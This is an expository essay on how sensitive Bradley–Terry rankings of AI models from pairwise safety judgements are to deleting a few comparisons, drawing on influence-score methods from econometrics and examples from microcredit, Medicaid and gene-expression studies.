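# Whether pairwise-preference safety rankings survive the removal of a few comparisons

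## How pairwise comparisons become a ranking, and what it means for the ranking to survive

A pairwise-preference evaluation ranks AI models by having a judge choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers and evaluators sometimes use the method for safety, in which case the judge chooses the safer response. Suppose a developer has a few thousand such judgements comparing two candidate models and will release whichever model comes out ahead. Would the same model still come out ahead if a few of those judgements were removed?

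Some comparisons are always missing, mistaken or unrepresentative. People decline to answer, records get garbled, and, as Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) point out in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, the population a decision affects is never quite the one a study sampled. The *Leaderboard Changelog* of Arena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, lists both a filter against voters with anomalous patterns and a correction for votes that leaned towards the left-hand answer.

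### What one comparison records

That site began as Chatbot Arena, and most of the public data on pairwise rankings come from it. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two models chosen by the platform, and then votes for one answer, a tie, or both being equally poor. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask people to choose between answers instead of scoring them because it is hard to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading rubric, and a choice doesn't need one. By January 2024 they had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

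From here on, a *comparison* is one such judgement, recorded as a prompt, two models, and a win, loss or tie. The judge can be a volunteer, a paid expert or another language model that reads both answers and names the better one. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used the same arithmetic to analyse rankings from human and model judges, since both produce records in the same format. Comparisons about safety also use this format.

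Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that roughly 30–40% of comparisons in each of three Arena datasets were ties. Most ties don't seem to mean that the two models are equally good. How close the models' ratings were had almost no bearing on whether they tied, but ties were about 37% more likely on the very easiest prompts, presumably because any model can answer those. A safety evaluation full of harmless prompts would probably produce many ties for the same reason. If an evaluation records only a win, a loss or a tie, a tie between two dangerous answers looks the same as a tie between two safe ones.

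### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each AI model *i* a score θᵢ and assumes that

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

The probability that judges prefer *i* to *j* depends only on the *score gap*, θᵢ − θⱼ. Judges prefer *i* 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 52% when it is 0.08, and 73% when it is 1.

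Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the scores that maximize the product of the probabilities the formula assigns to the outcomes the judges actually gave. Under the fitted scores, each model's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. With two models and no ties, one can solve for the score gap by hand, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of one model's wins to its losses.

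Adding 5 to every score would leave every probability unchanged, so the data can determine only the differences between scores. Analysts therefore fix one score. Huang and colleagues set one model to zero, while Chatbot Arena rescaled its scores and set Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to 1,114. Neither choice affects the order. The lack of a natural zero matters a good deal for safety, because no score means "safe", and a model can win by a wide margin even when every model compared is dangerous.

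The fit also depends on assumptions that real data may violate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two: the comparisons come from unbiased sampling, and a chain of comparisons links every model to every other. A third is that preferences line up on a single scale. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the procedure still produces a ranking, but Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

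The original model also does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, and Huang and colleagues after it, count every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the same method as counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. The two versions give identical scores because doubling all the weights does not change which scores maximize the likelihood. Models by Rao and Kupper (1967) and by Davidson (1970) instead give ties their own probability, which rises as the two scores get closer. That pattern does not fit well with what Tang and colleagues found.

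### What it means to survive

The *removal fraction* α is the largest share of a dataset's N comparisons that someone may delete, and they may choose which ones. Estimating the scores again from the remaining comparisons is called a *refit*. If a different model ranks first after the refit, the deleted comparisons are a *flipping set*. A *certificate of survival* is a proof that no set of a stated size or smaller is a flipping set.

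The deletions here are the most damaging ones possible. A ranking can survive the loss of a random tenth of its data and still flip if a particular dozen comparisons are removed.

Huang and colleagues also define survival for longer lists, calling a ranking *top-k robust* at level α if no deletion of up to αN comparisons changes which k models lead it. The five leaders of a top-5 robust ranking may still change places among themselves. Somebody choosing one model to release needs k = 1. The model in first place is the one with the highest estimated score. Arena now publishes a model's position by score as its "raw rank", next to the range of ranks that the confidence intervals allow.

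Huang and colleagues also prove that the leading group changes exactly when some model inside it falls below some model outside it. With M models and a leading group of k, there are therefore k(M − k) pairs to check. For first place among ten models, there are nine pairs, the leader against each rival.

### Two models, worked exactly

With two models, the one that wins more comparisons ranks first. Suppose the judges made 1,000 comparisons, with no ties, and the leader won 520 to 480. The score gap is ln(520/480), or 0.08. Deleting the leader's losses only helps the leader, so reversing the order requires deleting its wins. Removing 40 wins ties the models at 480 each, and removing 41, or 4.1% of the data, puts the other model ahead.

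The same count also yields the proof in the other direction. Whichever 40 comparisons anyone deletes, the leader keeps at least 480 wins and its rival has at most 480, so the rival cannot get in front. Forty-one of the leader's wins are a flipping set, then, and the previous sentence is a certificate of survival for 40. (Anyone who counts a tie as losing first place should make it 39.)

If the leader wins a share p of N comparisons, it is ahead by (2p − 1)N, and reversing the order takes one more removal than that, or about 2p − 1 as a fraction of the data. When the score gap is small, this fraction is close to half the gap, so a gap of 0.08 means removing about 4% of the comparisons.

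The formula no longer contains N. Reversing a result of 5,200 wins to 4,800 takes 401 removals out of 10,000, and reversing 52,000 to 48,000 takes 4,001 out of 100,000, both about 4%. More comparisons give a more precise estimate of the win rate, but they don't raise the fraction that must be removed. A stronger preference does raise it, from about 1% of the data at a win rate of 50.5% to about 20% at 60%. Broderick and colleagues found the same behaviour in a much wider class of statistical analyses. The sensitivity they measured depends on how strong an effect is relative to the noise in the data, and it does not disappear as the sample grows.

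So for two models, the removal test adds no information beyond the win rate. A developer who knows that judges preferred the chosen model 52% of the time can easily work out the 4%. The calculation does give a sense of scale, because the developer can compare forty-one judgements with the number of careless or mislabelled ones that a dataset of that size might plausibly contain.

Ties change the percentage of comparisons that must be removed to flip the ranking, but not the number. Adding 500 ties to the example makes them a third of the new total, which is about the usual share. Each tie gives both models one win and one loss, so the leader's margin doesn't change and the smallest flipping set still has 41 comparisons, now out of 1,500, or 2.7%. The formula still holds if p counts a tie as half a win. From the same votes, an evaluator who discards ties before counting will report 4.1% and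 one who keeps them will report 2.7%, so a removal fraction means little unless the evaluator states what total it is based on.

A thousand comparisons is also a realistic number. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes to list a model, and most models collect more, according to its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The counting argument does not cover this case, because a model earns those votes against many different opponents.

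### Finding a flipping set and ruling one out

With three or more models, the gap between first and second place depends on how each of the two did against every other model. Deleting the runner-up's loss to a weak third model can lift it past the leader, even though the leader wasn't part of that comparison. A table of wins is therefore no longer enough to find the smallest set of comparisons whose removal puts the runner-up first. Testing every set is also infeasible, because there are about 1.6 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 10 comparisons out of 3,000, and each would require refitting the ranking.

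Researchers therefore search with shortcuts. Huang and colleagues use influence scores, which estimate how much each single comparison matters without refitting, to pick a set of comparisons whose removal seems likely to change the order. They then delete the set and refit. If the order changes, that proves the ranking depends on those comparisons, however rough the estimates were, and anyone with the data can repeat the check. They used this method to show that removing two of the 57,477 votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset changes which model ranks first.

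If the order does not change, they have learned only that removing that particular set doesn't change it. Removing another set of the same size still might, and they concede that an empty search does not establish that a ranking is robust. But they sometimes use the word more loosely, as when they describe one benchmark as robust at the 1% level. I would read "robust" there as meaning only that their search found no set that small whose removal changes the order.

 

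*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in AI testing generally: one failure proves that a system is not robust, but passing a test suite does not certify that it is.

A certificate has to rule out every small flipping set, including those a search would miss. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, worked on both finding such sets and ruling them out for ordinary regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relation to data. They reported that ruling them out remained a serious computational bottleneck for regressions with three or more dimensions.

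Any flipping set gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest one, and any certificate gives a lower bound. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) gives an example from a study of whether democracies publish more accurate growth figures than dictatorships. Earlier search methods had found a set of 2.8% of the observations whose removal reverses the study's main conclusion, but could not rule out a much smaller set. Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that removing any set of 0.7% or less would not reverse it. The smallest flipping set is therefore between 0.7% and 2.8% of the observations, and neither method can narrow that range further.

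A single flipping set against any one rival shows that first place does not survive, but a certificate that it does survive must hold against all M − 1 rivals.

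## The econometric method for finding the most influential observations

Huang and colleagues took their influence scores from a method that Broderick and colleagues developed for economics. An economist who finds that a cash-transfer programme raised household spending can use it to check whether the finding depends on a handful of households. The method works for most estimates that solve a smooth set of equations, including those from ordinary regression and maximum likelihood, and Bradley–Terry scores.

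Broderick, Giordano and Meager posted the paper in 2020 and revised it in 2021. The journal version came out in 2026 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. Giordano's web page *Publications and preprints* lists it as two papers, one with the definitions and experiments and one with the theory, and Giordano is now the first author. The 2021 draft is a single paper with Broderick as first author.

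### Why nobody can try every subset

The 2021 draft defines the *most influential set* as the set of at most αN observations whose removal changes the result most, and the Maximum Influence Perturbation as the change it produces. The reverse problem is to find the smallest fraction of the data whose removal produces a change of a given size. When that change is a different model in first place, the fraction is the size of the smallest flipping set.

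Refitting the model without each possible subset is too slow even for a small dataset. There are about 1.05 billion ways to remove four observations, or 1%, from a dataset of 400, and at one second per analysis, trying them all would take 33 years. Broderick and colleagues note that Young (2019) found that even removing every pair required too much computation. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues extend the method to Bayesian models fitted by simulation, which take longer to run, and estimate that checking every subset in one example would take around 10⁴⁸ years.

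### From weights to influence scores

The method treats deleting an observation as lowering its weight from 1 to 0. In the original analysis, every observation has a weight of 1. Because a weight can also take values in between, such as 0.99, we can use calculus to find how fast the result changes as a single weight starts to fall, without refitting the model.

The estimate θ̂ has to be the solution of an equation of this form:

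Σₙ wₙ G(θ̂, dₙ) = 0

Here dₙ is the nth observation and wₙ is its weight. For a maximum likelihood estimate, G is the slope of that observation's log-likelihood, so it measures the direction and strength of the observation's pull on the estimate. At the solution, the weighted slopes sum to zero.

There is usually no formula for θ̂ in terms of the weights, because the equation defines it only indirectly. The implicit function theorem covers this situation. If G is smooth and a certain matrix is invertible, θ̂ changes smoothly with the weights, and one can differentiate the equation as it stands. Raising wₙ a little has a direct effect on the sum, which is G(θ̂, dₙ). It also shifts θ̂, and that shift alters every term. Since the sum has to stay at zero, the two effects must cancel:

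G(θ̂, dₙ) + H · ∂θ̂/∂wₙ = 0, so ∂θ̂/∂wₙ = −H⁻¹ G(θ̂, dₙ)

H, the matrix that must be invertible, is the sum over all observations of the derivative of G with respect to θ. Everything on the right-hand side is available from the original fit.

An analyst usually cares about one number rather than all of θ̂, such as a single regression coefficient or the gap between two models' scores. Broderick and colleagues write this quantity of interest as φ. The chain rule turns the derivative of θ̂ into a derivative of φ, plus an extra term if φ depends on the weights directly, as a standard error does. The result is the influence score ψₙ of observation n, which automatic differentiation software can compute without manual algebra.

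In the earlier contest of 5,200 wins to 4,800, the fitted probability that the leader wins is 0.52, and the score gap is 0.0800. A win for the leader contributes G = 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, and a loss contributes −0.52. The derivative of G is −0.52 × 0.48 for every comparison, so H is −2,496. The influence score of a win on the score gap is therefore 0.48/2,496, or 1/5,200, and that of a loss is −1/4,800. Deleting one of the leader's wins should thus narrow the gap by about 1/5,200. The influence scores sum to zero over the whole dataset, as they do for any estimate of this kind.

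For a set of observations, the method adds up the separate effects. Formally, this is a first-order Taylor expansion in the weights:

φ after deletion ≈ φ̂ − (sum of ψₙ over the deleted observations)

Under this approximation, the effect of removing one observation doesn't depend on which others are removed, so the analyst can sort the observations by score instead of searching billions of subsets. By convention, the analyst defines φ so that overturning the conclusion requires an increase. The worst set is then the αN observations with the most negative scores, or all those with negative scores if there are fewer than αN. The sum of their scores, with its sign reversed, is the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. To find how many observations must be removed to reach a given change, the analyst adds up the scores, starting with the most negative, until the total is large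 enough.

The procedure consists of the original fit, N quick calculations and a sort. For a regression on about 16,500 households, Broderick and colleagues' software took a fraction of a second.

### What the refit proves

The last step is to refit the model without the observations that the influence scores picked out. Let Ψ be the largest change that any allowed deletion can produce. Since removing these observations is one of the allowed deletions, the change after refitting is an exact lower bound on Ψ, which gets tighter as the approximation improves.

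The AMIP isn't an upper bound, because it can be too small, and an upper bound would have to cover the sets that nobody has refitted. In the contest of 5,200 wins to 4,800, the approximation implies that deleting 410 of the leader's wins narrows the gap by 410/5,200, or 0.0788, which leaves the leader just in front. But the leader would then have 4,790 wins to its rival's 4,800. Each deletion makes the remaining wins count for slightly more, which a straight-line approximation doesn't account for. Summing the influence scores gives 417 deletions to change the leader, when 401 are enough.

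Here the refit would expose the error, because the leader's wins are all interchangeable and the method has picked a set as damaging as any other. In less uniform data, the scores can also pick the wrong set, for instance when observations mask one another. Refitting can't help in that case. *Approximations to Worst-Case Data Dropping* (2025) reports realistic regression datasets in which many such approximations miss a small set whose removal overturns the result.

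Broderick and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions and for small enough α, the approximation is off by at most C₁α, whichever set is deleted, while the change itself is at most C₂√α. The error bound therefore shrinks faster than the bound on the change as α falls. At α = 0.01, for example, α is a tenth of √α. If C₁ were known and small, the AMIP plus C₁α would be an upper bound on Ψ, and a conclusion would be certain to survive whenever that sum was less than the change needed to overturn it. But they don't expect the constants to be useful in practice, because the proof relies on many loose inequalities and may in some cases require α to be below 1/N, which is less than one observation.

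Sometimes the approximation finds no way to overturn a result, however much data one deletes. This can be an artifact of the approximation rather than strong evidence that the result would survive. In a two-model contest, the influence scores of the leader's wins always add up to 1. If the score gap is more than 1, which corresponds to a win rate above 73%, the approximation wrongly implies that the leader would stay ahead even if all its wins were deleted. Broderick and colleagues advise reading such a result as meaning that deleting a small fraction of the data would not overturn the result, and that the approximation is unreliable for large fractions.

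### Which change counts as overturning a result

The method needs a quantity of interest that changes smoothly, so it can't use a rank, which jumps from one whole number to the next and has no useful derivative. It can use the gap between two models' scores, which crosses zero when their order reverses. The analyst therefore has to express the conclusion being tested as a smooth quantity φ and a distance Δ that φ must move to overturn it.

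Broderick and colleagues do this for three kinds of change. Suppose an estimate θ̂ is positive and statistically significant, with standard error s, so its 95% confidence interval runs from θ̂ − 1.96s to θ̂ + 1.96s.

- For a *change of sign*, the estimate itself has to fall to zero, so φ = −θ and Δ = θ̂.
- For a *loss of significance*, the lower end of the interval has to fall to zero, so φ = −(θ − 1.96s) and Δ = θ̂ − 1.96s.
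- For a *significant result of the opposite sign*, the upper end has to fall to zero as well, so φ = −(θ + 1.96s) and Δ = θ̂ + 1.96s.

The standard error depends on the data too, so in the last two cases each observation's influence score includes its effect on s.

In the same contest between two models, the score gap of 0.080 has a standard error of 0.020, so the lead is significant. With only two models, one can find the exact number of deletions by removing one of the leader's wins, then two, and so on, and compare it with the number that the influence scores imply.

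| Change | Deletions implied by the influence scores | Fewest deletions that actually do it |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is no longer significant | 211 | 207 |
| The other model leads | 417 | 401 |
| The other model leads significantly | 627 | 591 |

Someone who says that a safety ranking "changes" after removing 2% of the data could mean any of these. In this example, removing 2.1% of the data makes the lead uncertain, but putting the other model first takes about twice as many deletions. The approximation also gets worse as the number of deletions rises, from a 2% overestimate in the top row to 6% in the bottom row.

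The order of difficulty can differ when the original result was not significant. In a microcredit trial in Mexico, for example, the estimated effect on profits was not significant. Broderick and colleagues needed to delete one household to change its sign, and 15 to produce a significant effect in the new direction.

A developer choosing between models usually releases whichever ranks first, so only a change of sign would alter the choice. If the developer releases the new model only when it is significantly safer than the old one, the change to test for is a loss of significance.

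### Signal, noise and shape

Broderick and colleagues show that three quantities determine whether the approximation flags a result as fragile. The *signal* is Δ, the distance that φ has to move. The *noise*, σ, measures the typical size of the influence scores:

σ² = (1/N) Σₙ (Nψₙ)²

A single observation's influence shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows, and the factor N offsets this. Under the usual conditions, dividing the noise σ by √N gives the robust standard error of φ, which stays valid when some of the model's assumptions fail. In the two-model example, σ is 2.00 and N is 10,000, so the standard error is 2.00/√10,000 = 0.020.

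The *shape*, T, describes how much of the total influence the most extreme observations have. Dividing each Nψₙ by σ gives scores with an average of zero and an average square of one. T is the sum of the αN most negative scores, divided by N, with the minus sign dropped.

By construction the AMIP equals σ × T. The approximation predicts that deleting a fraction α will overturn the result when σT is at least Δ, or

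Δ/σ ≤ T

The left-hand side is a signal-to-noise ratio and does not depend on α. The shape depends on both α and the distribution of the scores, and it is at most √(α(1−α)).

The proof takes a few lines. Call the average of the deleted standardised scores −m, so that T = αm. All the scores average zero, so the ones that remain must average αm/(1−α). A group's average square is at least the square of its average. The average square over the whole dataset is therefore at least

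αm² + (1−α)(αm/(1−α))² = αm²/(1−α)

But that average square is 1 by construction, so m can be at most √((1−α)/α), and multiplying by α gives the limit. A dataset reaches it only if all the deleted scores are equal and all the remaining scores are equal, which means that the deleted group accounts for all the noise in the estimate.

When α is 1%, the limit is 0.0995. Real distributions fall well below it. Broderick and colleagues report a shape of 0.0266 for normally distributed scores and 0.0022 for the Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails. The Cauchy shape is smaller because a few huge scores inflate σ so much that the rest of the deleted 1% are small relative to it. Outliers do make a result more fragile, but they do so by increasing the noise, which also increases the standard error.

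Two evenly matched models fall between these cases. Every comparison then has a standardised score of +1 or −1, so deleting a fraction α of the data gives a shape of exactly α, or 0.01 for 1%. The noise is 2, so the condition Δ/σ ≤ T becomes "half the score gap is at most α", the same rule that simple counting gave for two models.

Since the shape varies so much less than the noise and the signal do, the signal-to-noise ratio does most of the work. For a change of sign one can read that ratio off a published table, because it equals the estimate divided by its robust standard error, divided again by √N. Suppose a study has 10,000 observations. If the influence scores are roughly normal, the approximation predicts that removing 1% will reverse any estimate that is less than about 2.7 standard errors from zero. If the estimate is more than 10 standard errors from zero, the limit on the shape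 means that the approximation can't flag it at 1%, whatever the distribution of the scores. (That is still only a statement about the approximation, so it isn't a certificate.)

### Why more data and a correct model do not cure it

As a dataset grows, each observation's influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the number of observations in a fixed fraction α grows in proportion to N, so the two effects cancel. The noise and the shape both converge to positive constants, and so does their product, the change that deletion can produce. If the signal converges to a value below that product's limit, the approximation will keep flagging the result however much data anyone collects.

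The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is 1.96σ/√N, which goes to zero as N grows, whereas the AMIP is σT, which does not because it isn't divided by √N. With normally distributed scores and α = 1%, the two are equal at about 5,400 observations. Beyond that, deleting the most influential 1% can move the estimate by more than the half-width of the confidence interval. For two evenly matched models, the shape T is smaller, so the two are equal at about 38,000 comparisons.

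This argument holds even when nothing is wrong with the data or the model. Broderick and colleagues tested it by simulating datasets of 5,000 observations from a straight-line relation with a true slope of 0.5 and normally distributed explanatory values and errors, then fitting the correct model. In a regression with a single explanatory variable, an observation's influence score is proportional to its explanatory value times its residual, so the influential points are those where both are large. The noise is roughly the spread of the errors divided by the spread of the explanatory values. In the datasets with the most noise, dropping less than 1% of the points would reverse the sign of the slope, according to the approximation, even though there were no aberrant points. In datasets with less noise, a much larger share would have to be dropped. They also refitted the model to one of the less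 noisy datasets after removing various fractions of the points, and the approximation was very good for fractions below 2.5%.

The same reasoning applies to findings of no difference. A result is non-significant when the estimate is within 1.96σ/√N of zero, and that band narrows as N grows. Deleting a fixed fraction of the data can move the estimate by σT, which doesn't shrink as N grows. In a large enough dataset, deleting a small fraction can therefore always make a non-significant result significant. If two models split 10,000 comparisons evenly, deleting about 2% of the data, all of it wins for one model, gives the other a significant lead. With a million comparisons, it takes about 0.2%. A claim that two models are equally safe because the difference isn't significant therefore becomes easier to overturn in this way as the data accumulate.

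Broderick and colleagues suggest treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in populations that differ somewhat from the one studied, rather than discarding it. In *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning* (2023), Broderick, Meager and three co-authors give the same reason for using the test. Broderick and colleagues also see little prospect of repairing a fragile result by changing the statistics. Analysts already try to choose estimators with low noise, since low noise means small standard errors, and the signal depends on the question and the facts. The remaining options are to ask a different question or collect different data. For a safety evaluation, this could mean using prompts on which the two models differ more clearly, provided the developer actually cares about those prompts.

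### Where the method came from

Most parts of this method are old. The simplest precursor is the jackknife, which repeats an analysis leaving out one observation at a time and uses the variation in the results to estimate a standard error. In 1972 Louis Jaeckel proposed the infinitesimal jackknife, which slightly reduces each observation's weight instead of deleting it. Its variance estimate is the sum of the squared influence scores, which equals σ²/N. The theorem for the removal test extends an error bound from *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a 2019 paper by Giordano, Broderick and three co-authors.

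Frank Hampel developed the corresponding theory for whole distributions, notably in a 1974 paper on what he called the influence curve. Hampel's influence function measures how much a statistic changes when one mixes a very small amount of extra probability at a point d into the distribution of the data:

IF(d) = limit, as ε → 0, of [statistic(mixture with a share ε at d) − statistic(original)] / ε

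If the original distribution is the observed dataset and d is one of its points, the influence function equals Nψₙ, so each influence score is Hampel's function evaluated at that data point and divided by N. Hampel and others in robust statistics wanted to design estimators that a few wildly wrong values could not ruin, so they checked whether the function is bounded. For ordinary regression it is unbounded, because making a single data point extreme enough can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The removal test only deletes points and does not change their values. Ordinary regression can pass it comfortably when the signal is strong, while a weak signal can make an analysis fail even if the data contain no outliers.

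R. Dennis Cook's 1977 paper on influential observations introduced Cook's distance, which measures how far all of a regression's fitted values move when one case is left out. For linear regression, an exact formula gives this distance without a refit, using the size of the case's residual and how unusual its explanatory values are. Logistic regression has no such formula, because software computes its estimate in repeated steps. Daryl Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) therefore approximates the estimate without the case by taking one step towards it from the full-data estimate. Of these methods, Pregibon's is the most relevant to AI rankings, because the Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression.

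These diagnostics deal with one case at a time, so they can miss a pair of cases that hide each other's influence. In *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986), Cook put a weight on every case and let all the weights change together. He measured how much worse the resulting estimate fits the original data and looked for the combination of small weight changes that worsens the fit fastest. Because the original estimate fits the data best, the loss of fit has zero slope there, and he had to use its curvature. Broderick and colleagues can use the slope because their φ is a particular conclusion, such as the sign of an effect, and the original estimate isn't generally a maximum or minimum of φ.

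The econometric method added a way to use influence scores to test whether a decision would change. Cook's distance identifies cases that deserve a second look, but it does not show whether removing 1% of the data could reverse the finding that a programme worked. To test that, an analyst names the finding in advance, limits how much data can be removed, and adds up the scores of the observations whose removal would most weaken the finding. The signal-to-noise ratio explains why large, well-conducted studies can fail this test.

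## What removal tests found in economics and biology

Broderick and colleagues tried their method on several published economics studies. They also refitted each analysis, so most of their findings don't depend on the approximation.

### One household in Mexico

In a microcredit trial in Mexico, published in 2015, Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman randomly varied access to small loans among about 16,500 households. Access lowered business profits by an estimated average of $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. The standard error was $5.88, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

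The original microcredit estimate was −4.55, and in a 2022 talk Broderick and colleagues said its policy implication was to disinvest in microcredit. One household had an influence score of 4.95, which implied that removing it would raise the estimate to about 0.40. When they removed it, the estimate was 0.40, with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 households gave a significant gain of 7.03, with a standard error of 2.55, and removing a different 14 gave a significant loss of 10.96. Each of these removals dropped fewer than one household in a thousand.

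The drop in the standard error shows how unusual that one household was among the 16,500 in the study. The squared influence scores add up to the variance of the estimate, which is about 34.6. This household contributes 4.95², or 24.5, which is about 71% of the total.

The Mexican trial is one of seven, each from a different country, that economists usually treat as the best evidence on microcredit. In all seven, removing less than 1% of the households changed either the sign of the effect on profits or its significance. Removing a single household reversed the sign in Ethiopia too, and made a non-significant gain significant in both Bosnia and India. A large sample did not protect a trial from this sensitivity. Mongolia had the smallest trial, with just under 1,000 households, but reversing its sign took 16 of them, or 1.7%.

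Broderick and colleagues also checked whether the seven effects on profits were fragile because none was statistically significant. They repeated the analysis with spending on "temptation goods" such as alcohol and cigarettes, which varies less than profits, and found the results only somewhat less fragile. In Bosnia and India, microcredit significantly reduced this spending, yet removing 1% of the households or fewer still reversed the sign of the effect.

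### Medicaid and cash transfers

A health insurance experiment in Oregon is a better test of whether only noisy studies are fragile. In 2008 the state held a lottery among 90,000 people who wanted to join Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) surveyed participants a year later, and the 23,741 responses showed better health among the winners on all seven measures, mostly with p-values well below 0.01.

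For most of the seven measures, removing around 0.5% of the responses reversed the sign of the estimated effect. Reversing the result for whether people rated their health as better than fair took a little over 1%, the most of any measure. Only about a quarter of the lottery winners had Medicaid by the end, so the economists had estimated both the effect of winning and the effect of being insured. Both sets of estimates were about equally sensitive to removing responses.

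Some results from Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households, were fragile and others were durable. Angelucci and De Giorgi (2009) found that the payments raised consumption among both the poor households that received them and better-off neighbours who did not. The table compares some of these results, and a refit confirmed every change.

| Result | Estimate (standard error) | Removed to reverse the sign | Removed to change significance |
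|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit in Mexico, profits | −4.55 (5.88) | 1 (0.01%) | 14 (0.08%) |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 0.099 (0.018) | 155 (0.66%) | 100 (0.43%) |
| Medicaid, days of normal activity | 1.32 (0.56) | 73 (0.33%) | 10 (0.05%) |
| Progresa, neighbours, last period | 21.5 (9.4) | 30 (0.70%) | 3 (0.07%) |
| Progresa, recipients, last period | 33.9 (4.5) | 697 (6.63%) | 435 (4.14%) |

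Reversing the sign of the Medicaid estimate for "health not poor" takes almost the same fraction of the data as reversing the sign of the estimate for Progresa's neighbours, even though the Medicaid estimate is 5.5 standard errors from zero and the neighbours' estimate is only 2.3. The theory predicts this because the two signal-to-noise ratios, found by dividing the number of standard errors by √N, are nearly equal. The ratio is 0.036 for Medicaid, with about 23,500 people, and 0.035 for the neighbours, with about 4,300 households.

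The ratio for Progresa's recipients in the last period is about twice as high, at 0.074, and this result held up best. The smallest set the method found that reversed its sign was 6.6% of the data, and the smallest that produced a significant effect in the opposite direction was 9.4%, the largest removal in any of the published tables. Broderick and colleagues describe some of their results as robust up to 5% and even 10% removal. Robust here means that the influence scores identified no smaller set that changed the result, which doesn't prove that none exists.

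Angelucci and De Giorgi had already dropped households with very high consumption, all of them among the better-off neighbours. The neighbours' results were still the fragile ones, so trimming outliers had not made them robust.

### A more elaborate model, and a failed prediction

Meager, one of the method's developers, had combined the seven microcredit trials in a Bayesian model designed to handle extreme profits and share information between countries. The model has separate parameters for households with profits and households with losses. For profitable households, the estimated average effect of microcredit was positive, and its 95% interval excluded zero. Removing nine of roughly 35,000 households made the interval include zero, and removing 74, or 0.21%, reversed the estimate's sign.

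The same model also produced the method's clearest failure. Broderick and colleagues looked for the 0.5% of households whose removal would most reduce the spread in microcredit's effect between countries. For the parameter describing loss-making households, the approximation predicted that the spread would shrink to about a sixth of its original size. When they refitted the model without the selected households, the spread was almost nine times larger. A spread can't fall below zero, and this one started close to that limit, where a straight-line approximation is unreliable.

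### A ranked list of gene sets

*Could Dropping a Few Cells Change the Takeaways from Differential Expression?* (Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick, 2023) applied the method to a ranking in biology. The paper reanalysed 1,440 goblet cells, which produce mucus in the gut, from 12 healthy people and 14 people with ulcerative colitis. The original analysis compares the activity of each of 10,502 genes in healthy and inflamed tissue. Biologists then usually check which *gene sets*, groups of genes with a shared function, contain surprisingly many of the significant genes, and build their account of the disease around the top ten sets.

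For individual genes, removing a few cells was predicted to change statistical significance far more often than direction, meaning whether inflammation raises or lowers a gene's activity. Under one of the standard significance tests, the method predicted that removing less than 1% of the cells could erase the significance of 1,345 genes, about half of those flagged. For 213 genes, removing one cell would be enough. But no significant gene was predicted to change direction with up to 1% of the cells removed, and only four were with up to 2% removed.

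Shiffman and colleagues checked many of these predictions. For 127 of the genes that seemed to depend on a single cell, they removed the cell, refitted every gene and repeated the correction for multiple testing. All 127 genes lost significance.

The top-ten list needed a different approach, because ranks have no useful derivative. They identified genes close to the significance threshold in the top ten gene sets and in those ranked 11th to 30th. Starting from each cell in turn, they built groups of cells whose removal, according to their combined influence scores, would make genes in the top ten sets lose significance and genes in the lower-ranked sets gain it. They then removed the most promising groups and recomputed the list.

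Among gene sets that were more active in the disease, removing one cell replaced two of the top ten, and removing 14 cells replaced five. Among the less active ones, removing one cell replaced three of the top ten, and removing 28 replaced six. A variant of the search that generally performed worse found a different set of 28 cells whose removal replaced seven, so the main search had missed a more damaging set.

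Changing at least one member of a top ten is easier than changing the leader, because the tenth and eleventh places may be nearly tied. Gene sets also share genes, so removing one cell can shift several sets at once. The study covers one cell type from one dataset and treats cells from the same person as independent, so these percentages may not be typical of gene-expression studies.

### Is the influence more than chance would produce?

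Every dataset has a most influential set, so Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, ask whether that set's influence is larger than expected from random sampling.

They work with least-squares regression, where an exact formula gives the influence of any set without a refit. With one explanatory variable x, centred on zero, and residuals r, removing a set S changes the slope by

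Δ(S) = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed points) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points)

The numerator adds up the separate contributions. The denominator shrinks as points are removed, an effect that the first-order approximation ignores.

The most influential set is the one that maximizes Δ over all sets of its size, so its influence behaves like a maximum rather than an average. For large samples, Konrad and Kuschnig derive two possible distributions for it:

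- Gumbel: P(largest influence ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − a)/b))
- Fréchet: P(largest influence ≤ x) = exp(−((x − a)/b)^(−ξ))

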